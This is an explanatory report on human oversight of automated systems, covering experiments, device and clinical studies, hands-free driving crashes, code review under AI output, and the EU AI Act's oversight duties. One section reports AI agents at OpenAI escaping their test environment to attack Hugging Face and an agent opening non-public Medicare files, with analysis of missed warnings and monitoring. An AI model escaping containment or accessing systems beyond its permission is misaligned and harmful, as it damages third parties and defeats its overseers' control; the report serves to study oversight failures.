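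The Mars task would suit a proper comparison. Researchers could show one group the weather, tell a second group which kind of weather makes the computer fail, give a third group both pieces of information and give a fourth neither. People who knew only the computer's weakness should at most become warier in general, catching more errors but also raising more false alarms. People who knew both should be able to reject the computer's advice on days when the weather makes it fail and accept it on other days. If they did no better than people who saw only the weather, the case for teaching overseers about a system's processing would be much weaker.

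*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that coding agents create the out-of-the-loop problem for developers and so weaken oversight. The argument fits developers' complaints that they feel distant from the code they have to review, but the paper assumes the loss of situation awareness instead of measuring it. None of the experiments on coding compared developers who had written part of the code with developers who had only watched.

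### Why informed people still miss errors

None of these experiments measured a rise in actual awareness and then found no change in oversight. In the closest cases, people had more information or felt surer but caught no more errors. These were the clinicians with visual explanations, the Mars commanders who marked every chart, and the reviewers with the new display. The information may not have improved their understanding, but even if it had, several other obstacles to oversight would remain.

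One factor is the time and effort that checking takes. In the coding experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks whose silent defect they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference is time spent on the repair, so it overstates how much longer they spent checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction required extra work. Someone who sees an error but decides that correcting it isn't worth the effort doesn't lack awareness of it.

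*Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not change how often pathologists showed automation bias, although there were few such cases. The paper suggests that time pressure may have made the errors more severe.

Incentives affect how much effort people think a check deserves. A participant in the coding experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth more work. In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, another person admitted knowingly skipping checks and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Telling such people more about the system would probably not change what they do.

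Skill limits what people can do with what they see. In five cases, participants in the coding experiment ran a test that exposed the defect, looked at the result and did not recognize what it meant. In four other cases, they recognized the defect but failed to repair it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that overseers lose their skill because the system now does the work that kept them in practice. It is an opinion piece, but its argument is consistent with the large gap between beginners and advanced programmers. A company that lets agents write all its code may have few advanced programmers left in ten years.

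Errors are rarer in practice than in laboratory experiments, which represent this obstacle worse than any other. The Mars computer was wrong in 40% of scenarios, half of the browsing agent's answers were wrong, and four of the six coding tasks began with a defect. The original overseer in the signal detection example had a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If half of 1,000 outputs are wrong, this person raises 200 justified objections and 50 unjustified ones, so 80% of the objections are right. If only 50 outputs are wrong, the same person, with the same ability, raises 20 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones, so only 17% are right and the rest waste somebody's time.

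People who notice this will probably start to object less, and their colleagues will encourage them to. The coding experiment offers weak evidence that this might happen quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people had the tasks in that order, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If one success is enough to make people less suspicious, an overseer who sees hundreds of correct results between errors will need some other reason to keep looking.

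## Deployed systems and incident reports

Between 2017 and 2025, researchers interviewed the same group of people with diabetes up to five times about the devices they used to manage it. Of the 29 who took part every time, 19 ended up looking at their glucose data mainly in response to an alarm or prompt. Studies of systems in everyday use can show a change like this, which an hour-long experiment can't, but researchers have less control over what people see and fewer chances to test what they know.

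### Eight years with a glucose monitor

The study in *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (Meng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) started with 37 patients. In 2017, 34 of them measured their glucose by pricking a finger. By 2025, all 29 who completed the study had used sensors that measure it continuously, and six people had automated insulin delivery.

In their first years with a glucose sensor, most patients were curious. They compared similar meals on different days, and pricked a finger when a reading didn't match how they felt. Later, apps began to show whether their glucose was rising or falling, and the patients stopped asking why. Eventually, many let the device run in the background. Several said that the constantly changing numbers had worn them out.

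Meng and colleagues name eight patients as the clearest examples of this pattern. All eight had a sensor and an app, and none had automated insulin delivery. So people can drift out of the loop even when a machine only monitors their condition and does not control their treatment.

One woman told the researchers that if her device didn't remind her of anything, she assumed her glucose was normal. They found that its volume was at the minimum and that she had severe hearing loss, so she had missed many alerts. Her awareness failed first at perception, because she didn't hear the alerts, and then at comprehension, because she took silence to mean that her glucose was normal. This second failure kept her from discovering the first. In 2021, she didn't notice that her glucose was low, but her sister saw it fall in their shared data and phoned to ask if she felt unwell. Distributed situation awareness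 describes this kind of compensation, which worked because the sister could see the data regardless of the woman's hearing.

Another patient's app predicted low glucose and suggested that he eat something. The app had done the projection for him, but he was busy and didn't perceive it, and he soon felt very dizzy. A third patient received an overdose when an automated delivery system malfunctioned, and now checks the data whenever something feels wrong. An interview about the aftermath can't establish whether this patient could have anticipated the overdose.

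The study is better evidence of what patients do than of what they know. Patients who no longer look at the curve may still understand how active insulin works, but the researchers didn't test this. The study had no comparison group, and the devices changed while the patients grew older and more experienced, so it can't isolate the effect of automation. The researchers report good agreement on how to classify what patients said (0.81, where 1 is perfect), but they calculated it after resolving their disagreements, which inflates the figure.

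Not everyone drifted. Seven of the 29 went only as far as sharing the interpretation with the device, though four of them had adopted sensors late and may not have had time to go further. Three others had shown little interest in interpreting their data from the start.

Meng and colleagues don't estimate how often disengagement leads to harm. For most patients on most days, disengagement is probably a relief, and relying on alarms is a reasonable way to use a monitor that works. But the case of the patient with the muted device shows that this arrangement depends on someone checking from time to time that the alarms still reach the person waiting for them.

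### Doctors who work with AI

Field studies of doctors could show whether trained professionals stay more alert. Two recent ones measured other things.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed the introduction of a tool called AI Consult in 15 Kenyan clinics run by the company Penda. It compared clinicians with and without access to the tool, using patient records and outcomes that the clinics routinely collected. Clinicians also answered a satisfaction survey, but it was anonymous, so researchers couldn't check whether those who liked the tool were also the ones who noticed its mistakes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

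The second study, *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), was a randomized trial at Ruijin Hospital that ran from September 2025 to April 2026. OrthoPilot, an AI system, used records, scans and laboratory results to advise physicians before they made their final decisions, and the physicians remained responsible for those decisions. The trial measured hospital efficiency, physicians' workload, nurses' workflow and patients' experience. Forty-two physicians rated their workload with and without the system.

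None of these outcomes shows whether physicians could tell bad recommendations from good ones. Patients may go home sooner because the advice was good or because physicians filtered out the bad advice. Workload may fall because the system takes over paperwork or because physicians stop checking its recommendations.

A hospital could learn more from data it already has by asking specialists to review random samples of the recommendations that physicians accepted and overrode, without telling them which were which. The review would show how often physicians accepted wrong recommendations (misses) and overrode correct ones (false alarms). This would measure oversight, which the Ruijin trial left to the physicians' sense of responsibility, but it would still not measure awareness.

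### Two crashes in hands-free cars

Accident investigators ask what a person failed to notice. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates two crashes that involved Ford's BlueCruise system. BlueCruise steers and controls the speed, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The car is not guaranteed to alert the driver when it needs help, so the driver is responsible for noticing problems.

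On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in hands-free mode hit a Honda stopped in its lane on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The car in front of the Ford had swerved into the next lane and avoided the Honda. Investigators found no sign that the Ford or its driver had braked or steered before the impact.

NTSB found that the driver was distracted by the infotainment system, relied too much on the automation and failed to respond to the Honda. In terms of the three levels:

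- **Perception:** the driver apparently didn't see the Honda, or saw it too late to react. At that speed, a car covers about 167 metres in five seconds.
- **Comprehension:** the driver behaved as if the car could deal with whatever lay ahead. According to NTSB, a stationary vehicle, at night and at motorway speed, was probably beyond its collision avoidance systems.
- **Projection:** the driver didn't foresee the collision, which follows from the other two.

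Only the failure of perception is well supported. NTSB infers overreliance from the driver's behavior, but people who know exactly what their car can't do also look at the navigation screen for too long. Someone would have had to ask the driver before the crash to find out what they believed about BlueCruise.

The Ford also had a camera that monitored the driver's gaze and warned drivers who looked away from the road for too long. But a brief glance ahead reset the timer, so the system missed repeated shorter looks away. To use invented numbers, if the warning came after five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked at a screen for four seconds and glanced up for half a second could spend almost 90% of the journey looking away without a warning.

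In the second crash, eight days later in Philadelphia, a Mach-E going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. According to NTSB, the Mach-E driver failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The gaze camera couldn't distinguish between looking at the road and looking at an object held in the same line of sight.

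Treating this crash mainly as a failure of awareness would be misleading. An impaired driver lacks what Sterz and colleagues call self-control, and better information about BlueCruise wouldn't have restored it. Speed also mattered. According to the NTSB, at 45 mph the car's systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. Ford's design allowed hands-free driving at 27 mph over the limit.

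### Reviewing twice as much code

In software companies, the amount of work that people are supposed to check has begun to grow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

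The company reached its target after ten months. An active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of them. Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of code reviewers grew by only 50%, so each had about twice as many requests to review.

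| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change, because the company now handled about 310 pull requests for every 100 it had handled before. Of these, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number that received a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers hadn't become lazy. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though people could thoroughly review only a fairly fixed number of requests and approved the rest without comment.

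For nearly a third of the changes, awareness failed at the first level because no human reviewer looked at them. Silent approvals are harder to classify because the records don't show whether the reviewer read the change carefully and found nothing wrong or approved it without reading. When He and colleagues compared similar changes, those written by AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. This suggests that at least some reviewers took the AI-written changes seriously.

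The quality of the code didn't visibly suffer. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many repairs. But these measures miss defects that surface late, so they don't show that the lost reviews had been catching little. Reviewing is also meant to teach colleagues how the code works. A team that stops reading its own code may notice no problem for a year, then find during a breakdown that nobody has a usable mental model of it.

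Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report a similar decline in leading open-source AI projects, where code output rose and human review comments per line fell. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. Their evidence includes a remark by OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

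At the company He and colleagues studied, the main obstacle to reviewers' awareness was staffing. A reviewer with twice the requests and the same number of hours can't be aware of everything in them, however clear the display. Policy was also an obstacle. Late in the study, the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, having decided that no person needed to look at them. That may be sensible for spelling corrections. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes qualify and keep track of the code that people no longer review.

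The evidence comes from a single company that was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on it. Other companies would probably see a change in the same direction, but its size may differ.

### What overseers say they need

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops that also started from having too little time for too much material. Twelve people with experience of marking student work, half computer scientists and half psychologists, had to oversee an AI system that graded tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 graded answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

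Although they had been asked to oversee, most participants began with the job they knew, grading every test themselves and comparing the results. One participant blamed the layout, which looked like the exams they used to mark. Nearly everyone found the approach inefficient, and many felt frustrated or useless. On reflection, they preferred to check where errors were most likely or most harmful, such as answers given no points or full points, or students who had narrowly failed.

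The participants then described what they would need, and designed paper versions of a better interface. Their requests fall into four groups:

- **A clear role.** They wanted to know what they were responsible for. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual tests, because it invites people to judge every one.
- **Understanding of the AI.** They asked for its strengths and weaknesses, its confidence and the steps behind a grade.
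- **Meaningful work.** They wanted to make a difference to students, for instance by preventing an unfair fail.
- **Contact with others.** They wanted to discuss odd cases with fellow overseers. Some also wanted an AI with a human-like character, which the paper warns may increase bias.

The first two were connected. One participant said it was hard to concentrate on overseeing the system because they knew so little about it. People did not know where the AI was likely to fail, so they had no basis for skipping any of the tests and skipped none. This is the study's best support for the view that oversight depends on awareness of a system's processing, though it concerns where to direct attention more than how to judge a single result.

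However, the workshops didn't measure whether fulfilling these wishes would help anyone catch more errors. In the Minecraft experiment, the explanations that people rated highly slowed experts down. Fulfilling the request for meaningful work could also distort oversight. One participant enjoyed the task more after deciding to look only for grades that were too harsh, an approach that misses undeserved passes. The participants were between 20 and 32 years old, had hardly ever used AI for grading and did the job for 20 minutes, so their views may differ from those of people who have done it for years.

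### Who noticed OpenAI's agents, and when

In July 2026, during internal security evaluations, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several people could have noticed, at different times:

- **May.** The behaviour that led to the attack first emerged in OpenAI's research environment, more than two months before the incident, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).
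- **The weeks before the attack.** OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the company's own report.
- **11–13 July.** The agents attacked Hugging Face.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **20 July.** OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. It made this public the next day.

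Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed how OpenAI found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had known that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI had known that its agents had misbehaved, but they established that these were the same event only after they were in contact.

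Missing a warning sign is a failure of awareness, but someone who fails to act on one may have understood it and lacked the authority, time or inclination to stop the work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists remedies for both problems, including more monitoring and alerts and a stronger, centralized process for responding to incidents. These remedies don't prove what went wrong, since companies usually improve whatever they can after a scandal.

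According to the report, safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If that is right, the company had the means to notice the incident but hadn't applied them where its agents were running, and no amount of attentiveness could make up for their absence.

OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore omits most of the period in which OpenAI could have caught the problem early, and the week it took OpenAI to recognize the agents as its own. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account for both periods.

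A second case took longer to discover. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later. The dates alone don't show whether the access went unlogged or nobody read the log. Fixing a missing log takes engineering work, whereas an unread log requires people with time to read it, or software that picks out the entries they should see.

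### Where awareness failed

| Case | Level at which awareness failed | Obstacles other than awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with muted alarms | Perception of alerts, then comprehension of the silence | Volume setting, hearing loss |
| Patient who missed a forecast | Perception | Busy with something else |
| San Antonio crash | Perception; comprehension only by inference | A gaze monitor that brief glances could reset |
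| Philadelphia crash | Perception | Alcohol, speed, a gaze monitor that a phone could fool |
| Code review | Perception, for changes that nobody reviewed | Staffing, output target, automatic approval |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Perception of some early signs; comprehension of who was responsible | Safeguards missing from the research environment, perhaps authority to act |
| Medicare files | Perception | Logging or staffing |

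Perception appears in every row, partly because of how cases are classified. An outsider can often establish that someone didn't look, but rarely what someone who did look was thinking. A reviewer who reads a faulty change, misunderstands it and approves it leaves the same record as one who correctly approves a sound change.

Even so, the pattern is a useful correction to the display experiments, in which perception hardly varied. The most common problem in these cases was that nobody was looking, or that the information never reached the person who needed it. An explanation of the agent's reasoning would not have helped a developer who had 44 other changes to get through.

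### Hindsight, selection and missing measurements

Investigators know the outcome of an incident, so the warning signs can look more obvious to them than they did at the time. Once one knows that a Honda was stopped in the lane, the swerve of the car ahead looks like a clear warning, but to the driver behind it may have looked like any other lane change. Similarly, whether OpenAI's staff should have recognized the warning signs there depends on how many similar signs had turned out to be harmless. If there were 3 in two months, missing the important ones was careless, but if there were 3,000, even a good overseer might have overlooked them.

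Incident reports also cover only failures. NTSB doesn't investigate when a driver looks up from the navigation screen in time to avoid a crash. Two crashes therefore can't show how often drivers using BlueCruise lose track of the road, or whether they do so more than other drivers. Even the number of crashes is uncertain, because NTSB found that manufacturers differ in how they learn about and report crashes with partial automation, and that federal rules don't require cars to record the relevant data.

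The long-term studies by Meng and colleagues and He and colleagues avoid this problem because they followed people whether or not anything went wrong. But neither can tie changes in attention to bad outcomes, since one has no rates of harm and the other found no increase in the problems it could count. The reports on bad outcomes have no comparison with people who paid attention and avoided harm.

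Researchers and investigators did not measure awareness directly but inferred it from interviews, gaze, written comments and dates. For the crashes, this comes close to the circular reasoning that critics of situation awareness object to. Gaze recordings partly avoid this problem because they exist independently of the crash. For the San Antonio crash, investigators had recordings of the last five seconds.

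Bodkin and colleagues propose a direct test for companies that develop AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it, at short notice and without help from AI. At least one of them would have to be able to explain every important aspect. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they understood it.

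The audits need not be numerous. If the people responsible would fail on a quarter of all contributions, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. The proposal is untested, and auditors would find it difficult to separate what people understood when they approved the work from what they had crammed since. Passing would show that people understand their work, but not that they would catch a fault in it. Researchers could test whether better understanding goes with fewer missed faults by comparing audit grades with defects later found in the same code.

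## What EU law asks of overseers and how it could be tested

Comprehension audits are only a proposal, but the EU AI Act of 2024 already sets out what overseers should understand and be able to do. Its oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many medical devices and systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, have to design it so that people can oversee it, and deployers, the organizations that use it, have to supply those people. These duties don't apply yet, so nobody has had to prove compliance with them.

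The insulin calculator probably falls outside the Act because it only applies a fixed formula, and the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. A pump controlled by a machine-learning model would probably be covered, but a patient who wears it at home isn't a deployer, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The maker would have to make oversight possible, but no organization would have to check that the patient was able to oversee the pump.

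### The five parts of Article 14(4)

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do. The table shortens the list from the European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of July 2026) and matches it to the levels of situation awareness.

| Clause | What overseers should be able to do | What this requires |
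|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | Comprehension and perception, plus power to act for "address" |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Knowledge of their own tendencies |
| (c) | Correctly interpret the output | Comprehension |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power to act |
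| (e) | Intervene in its operation, or stop it safely | Power to act |

Two of the clauses depend on projection, though none mentions it. Clause (a) includes detecting "unexpected performance", and a radiologist can find a result unexpected only if they expected something else. Under clause (d), a radiologist may decide not to use a tool on a certain kind of scan, which makes sense only if they can predict that the tool will do badly on it.

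Clause (b) doesn't fit the three levels well, because it concerns the overseer more than the system. It is also easy to satisfy without improving oversight. A radiologist can know about automation bias and still rely too much on a tool that reports no bleeding.

The list goes further than the 2024 argument that awareness is the basis of oversight, because clauses (d) and (e) require powers that awareness can't provide. That makes it closer to the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. But lawmakers can be wrong about what oversight requires, so the list isn't evidence for either theory.

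### What Article 14 leaves open

Article 14 doesn't define a measure of effective oversight or set thresholds for it, such as what share of errors overseers should catch, how quickly they should act, or how many correct results they may reject. "Correctly interpret" comes closest to a standard, but the Article doesn't specify what share of outputs overseers must interpret correctly. The Act also requires only that the system enable people to perform oversight tasks "as appropriate and proportionate", not that they succeed.

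In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) criticized the drafts of the Act for requiring effective oversight with little guidance on how to achieve it. He conceded that such a general law might not be able to do more while no standards for oversight existed. The article in the final Act is no more specific.

In one of the amendments he discusses, the European Parliament wanted clause (e) to add that people should not interfere if this would increase risks or harm the system's performance. The final text leaves this out, so paragraph 4 contains nothing about unnecessary interventions. An overseer who rejected every result would be making full use of the power in clause (d). This would defeat the aim of paragraph 2, which is to prevent or minimize risks, but the Act gives no way of measuring that either.

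Article 14 sets only one numerical requirement for overseers, and it applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a public place. When such a system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two people each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. But if each correctly confirms 90% of true matches, both will confirm only 81%, so some correct identifications are lost too. Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since both people may well misjudge the same face. EU or national lawmakers can lift the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate.

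### Competent people, on paper and in practice

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The changes of July 2026 kept this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. Competence and training should help overseers understand the situation, and authority lets them act on it. The article doesn't mention attention, motivation or time, unless "support" covers them. A hospital that gave a well-trained radiologist twice as many scans as anyone could read carefully would meet the requirements for competence, training and authority, but arguably not the one for support.

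Article 26(3), quoted in full in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, also leaves deployers free to organize their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes companies that assume an organization chart is enough proof. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not whether they can do it.

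A related duty already applies to AI systems of all kinds. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Since July 2026, it has required them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, without having to guarantee a specific level in any individual. The change was meant to spare small companies a burden, but it also removed the Act's closest equivalent to a required level of knowledge for everyone who works with AI.

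### When the duties start to apply

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing job applicants.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

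The European Union gives late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons.

Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A provider that has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a radiology tool in 2032 that had never had to comply with Article 14, provided the tool first came on the market in July 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. AI tools that their makers change often may soon lose the exemption, depending on what counts as a significant change.

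The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit certain duties, including those in Article 14, for products whose own safety rules offer equivalent protection. Equivalence would be hard to show for medical devices. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Act with the Medical Device Regulation and found that the device regulation only partly covers human oversight.

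### The European standard on human oversight

Technical standards may eventually fill some of the gaps. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to specify measures and procedures for human oversight. Providers don't have to follow the resulting standard, but if the EU's Official Journal cites it, authorities will presume that products made in line with it meet the legal requirements it covers.

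The standard on oversight is still a draft. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists an earlier plan for a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, which CEN and CENELEC have since split into three parts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, gives 7 August 2026 as the publication date of the draft of Part 3, on human oversight, and 7 October as the deadline for public comments. DIN describes the draft as mainly for organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore be less useful to a hospital deciding how to train its radiologists than to the company that makes their software.

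The final version may come soon after the comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets the two bodies skip the final vote on an AI standard if the response to the draft is positive, and save any comments for the next version. If Part 3 takes this route, researchers who ask for tests with real users may have to wait for a second edition.

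Part 1, on logging, shows that a standard can be more specific than the Act. The draft in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* has providers ask whether the harm from a hazardous situation would be irreversible, and bases the rules for keeping logs on the answer. Part 3 could similarly base the required evidence of oversight on the possible harm. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and those guidelines could do the same for deployers.

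### A property of the system or an ability of its users

Until there is a standard or a ruling, Article 14 has two plausible readings. In the first, oversight is a property that providers build into a system and document. The article is mostly about how providers design the system and which measures they identify before selling it. The JRC, the Commission's research service, wrote in 2024 that a quality management system and a conformity assessment would ensure compliance. An assessor could check that the display shows a confidence score, the manual lists known weaknesses and the system has a stop button. Such checks are cheap and predictable, which matters to providers who face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

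On the second reading, oversight is something people do, so providers and deployers have to show that people can do it. Calero Valdez and colleagues point out that "transparency" suggests a technical property measurable on the system alone, whereas human oversight is much closer to how people experience and judge a system. They conclude that the Act can't be aiming only at technical criteria. The Act's use of "effectively" and "correctly" supports this conclusion, since nobody can tell from a manual whether its readers interpret a score correctly.

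The browsing-agent study shows how much the two readings can differ. Its new display would have scored well on a checklist, but the people who used it caught no more errors than before.

The second reading better suits the purpose of Article 14, and it could be practical. Makers of child-resistant packaging test a property of the bottle, that adults can open it, by having adults try. A provider could similarly test whether typical users can oversee its system. Deployers would still have a role, because a provider can't test the night shift of every hospital that buys its software. A hospital can test its own staff, but it can't redesign the display if they fail.

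### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed these policies alongside research on how people work with algorithms. As Laux reports, he concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. They rely on algorithmic advice too much or too little, and judge its accuracy poorly. According to Green, the rules then create a false sense of security and help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause.

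A radiologist on a busy night shift might accept a tool's "no bleeding" result and miss a bleed. The hospital's files would show that the radiologist had the training, the authority and a button to override the result. Those files would protect the vendor and the hospital, even though neither gave the radiologist enough time to look. Saghafian and colleagues describe the same imbalance in automated systems generally, where operators remain responsible for the consequences while becoming less involved and understanding less. Sterz and colleagues' conditions imply that a radiologist who had no real chance of noticing the bleed isn't morally responsible for missing it, regardless of what the files show.

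Oversight rules may also reassure the public too much. Laux cites research by Aoki in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they learned that a human was in the loop. That added trust is misplaced if the human rarely catches the system's errors.

In defence of the Act, its duties fall on organizations. Article 14 binds the provider and Article 26 the deployer, so a hospital whose radiologists can't oversee a tool has arguably broken the law itself. Laux offers a broader reply. He accepts that overseers are fallible and often badly motivated, and wants institutions to be designed on that assumption. He proposes six principles for this:

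- justification
- periodical mandates
- collective decisions
- limited competence of institutions
- justiciability and accountability
- transparency

The rule that two people must confirm an identification is a modest example of a collective decision.

Laux also separates overseers who can influence a decision before it is made from those who review it afterwards, for example by checking logs. The two groups need different safeguards. A radiologist under time pressure needs fewer scans to read, while an auditor may need independence from the department they audit.

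These replies answer Green's objection only if someone checks whether overseers can do their job. Otherwise, a hospital can defend itself with training certificates, and its duty to provide competent people protects it more than its patients. Green's conclusion may also be too general. Laux notes that the evidence on people's biases is disputed, and some later experiments found little automation bias. A hospital can test whether people can oversee a particular tool under particular conditions.

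### An illustration: assessing a radiology tool

The following example assessment uses invented numbers and is not a recognized way to prove compliance. A hospital uses a tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding, like the one Gaube and colleagues describe. It wants to know whether its radiologists can oversee the tool, so it combines three methods.

First, the radiologists fill in a questionnaire with the SIPA scale and some extra questions, such as whether they feel free to overrule the tool when the department is busy. Then they take a knowledge test on which kinds of bleeding the tool tends to miss, whether the maker has tested it on children, and what a probability score of 30% means.

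The trial with planted errors takes three months. The hospital adds 200 archived scans, whose correct diagnoses it knows, to a normal workload of 4,000. The tool missed a bleed in 20 of the archived scans and was right about the other 180. The radiologists know that such scans will appear, but not when. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The 20 errors are spread over thousands of scans, so they remain rare, unlike the errors in most laboratory experiments.

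| Clause | Questionnaire | Knowledge test | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Whether radiologists feel able to follow the tool | Whether they know its limits | Whether they notice its mistakes |
| (b) Automation bias | Whether they report guarding against it | Whether they know what it is | How much the tool's silence affects them |
| (c) Interpret output | Little | Whether they know what a score means | Whether they judge real results correctly |
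| (d) Disregard or override | Whether they feel free to | Whether they know how | Whether they do it when they should |
| (e) Interrupt safely | No | No | No |

The radiologists find 14 of the 20 bleeds that the tool missed, and wrongly overrule it on 9 of the 180 other scans. Their hit rate is 70% and their false alarm rate 5%. To measure automation bias, the hospital also has a comparable group read the same 20 scans without the tool, and this group finds 18 bleeds. The difference suggests that people look less carefully when the tool reports nothing. But with only 20 scans, the difference could easily be due to chance, so a real trial would need more scans.

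The Act doesn't set a threshold for deciding whether 70% is good enough, and at least two standards are reasonable readings of "effectively". The hospital could require its radiologists to miss no more bleeds with the tool than without it. Suppose it sees 400 bleeds a year, of which the radiologists would miss 12 without the tool, and the tool misses 20. If the radiologists accept all the tool's correct alerts, they have to find only 8 of those 20, or 40%, to meet this standard. At 70% they pass, because they miss 6, half as many as without the tool. The hospital could also require them to do as well on the tool's mistakes as people who read the same scans unaided. That would mean finding 90%, and they would fail.

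None of the three methods covers clause (e). A test could check whether overseers know where the stop button is, but not whether the tool comes to a halt in a safe state. In this hospital, a safe state would mean that every scan goes back to the ordinary queue and none keeps a "no bleeding" label from the faulty tool. The hospital can find out by running a drill. Someone announces a fault at 2 a.m., and the hospital records how long it takes to switch off the tool and whether any scans get lost.

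The trial would also fail to assess oversight of a tool that never shows some of its results to anyone. Shojaei and colleagues analyse a system that checks MRI scans for prostate cancer. When it is confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis, and only the remaining scans go to a radiologist. Radiologists never see the results for the other scans, so they cannot override them, however well they understand the system.

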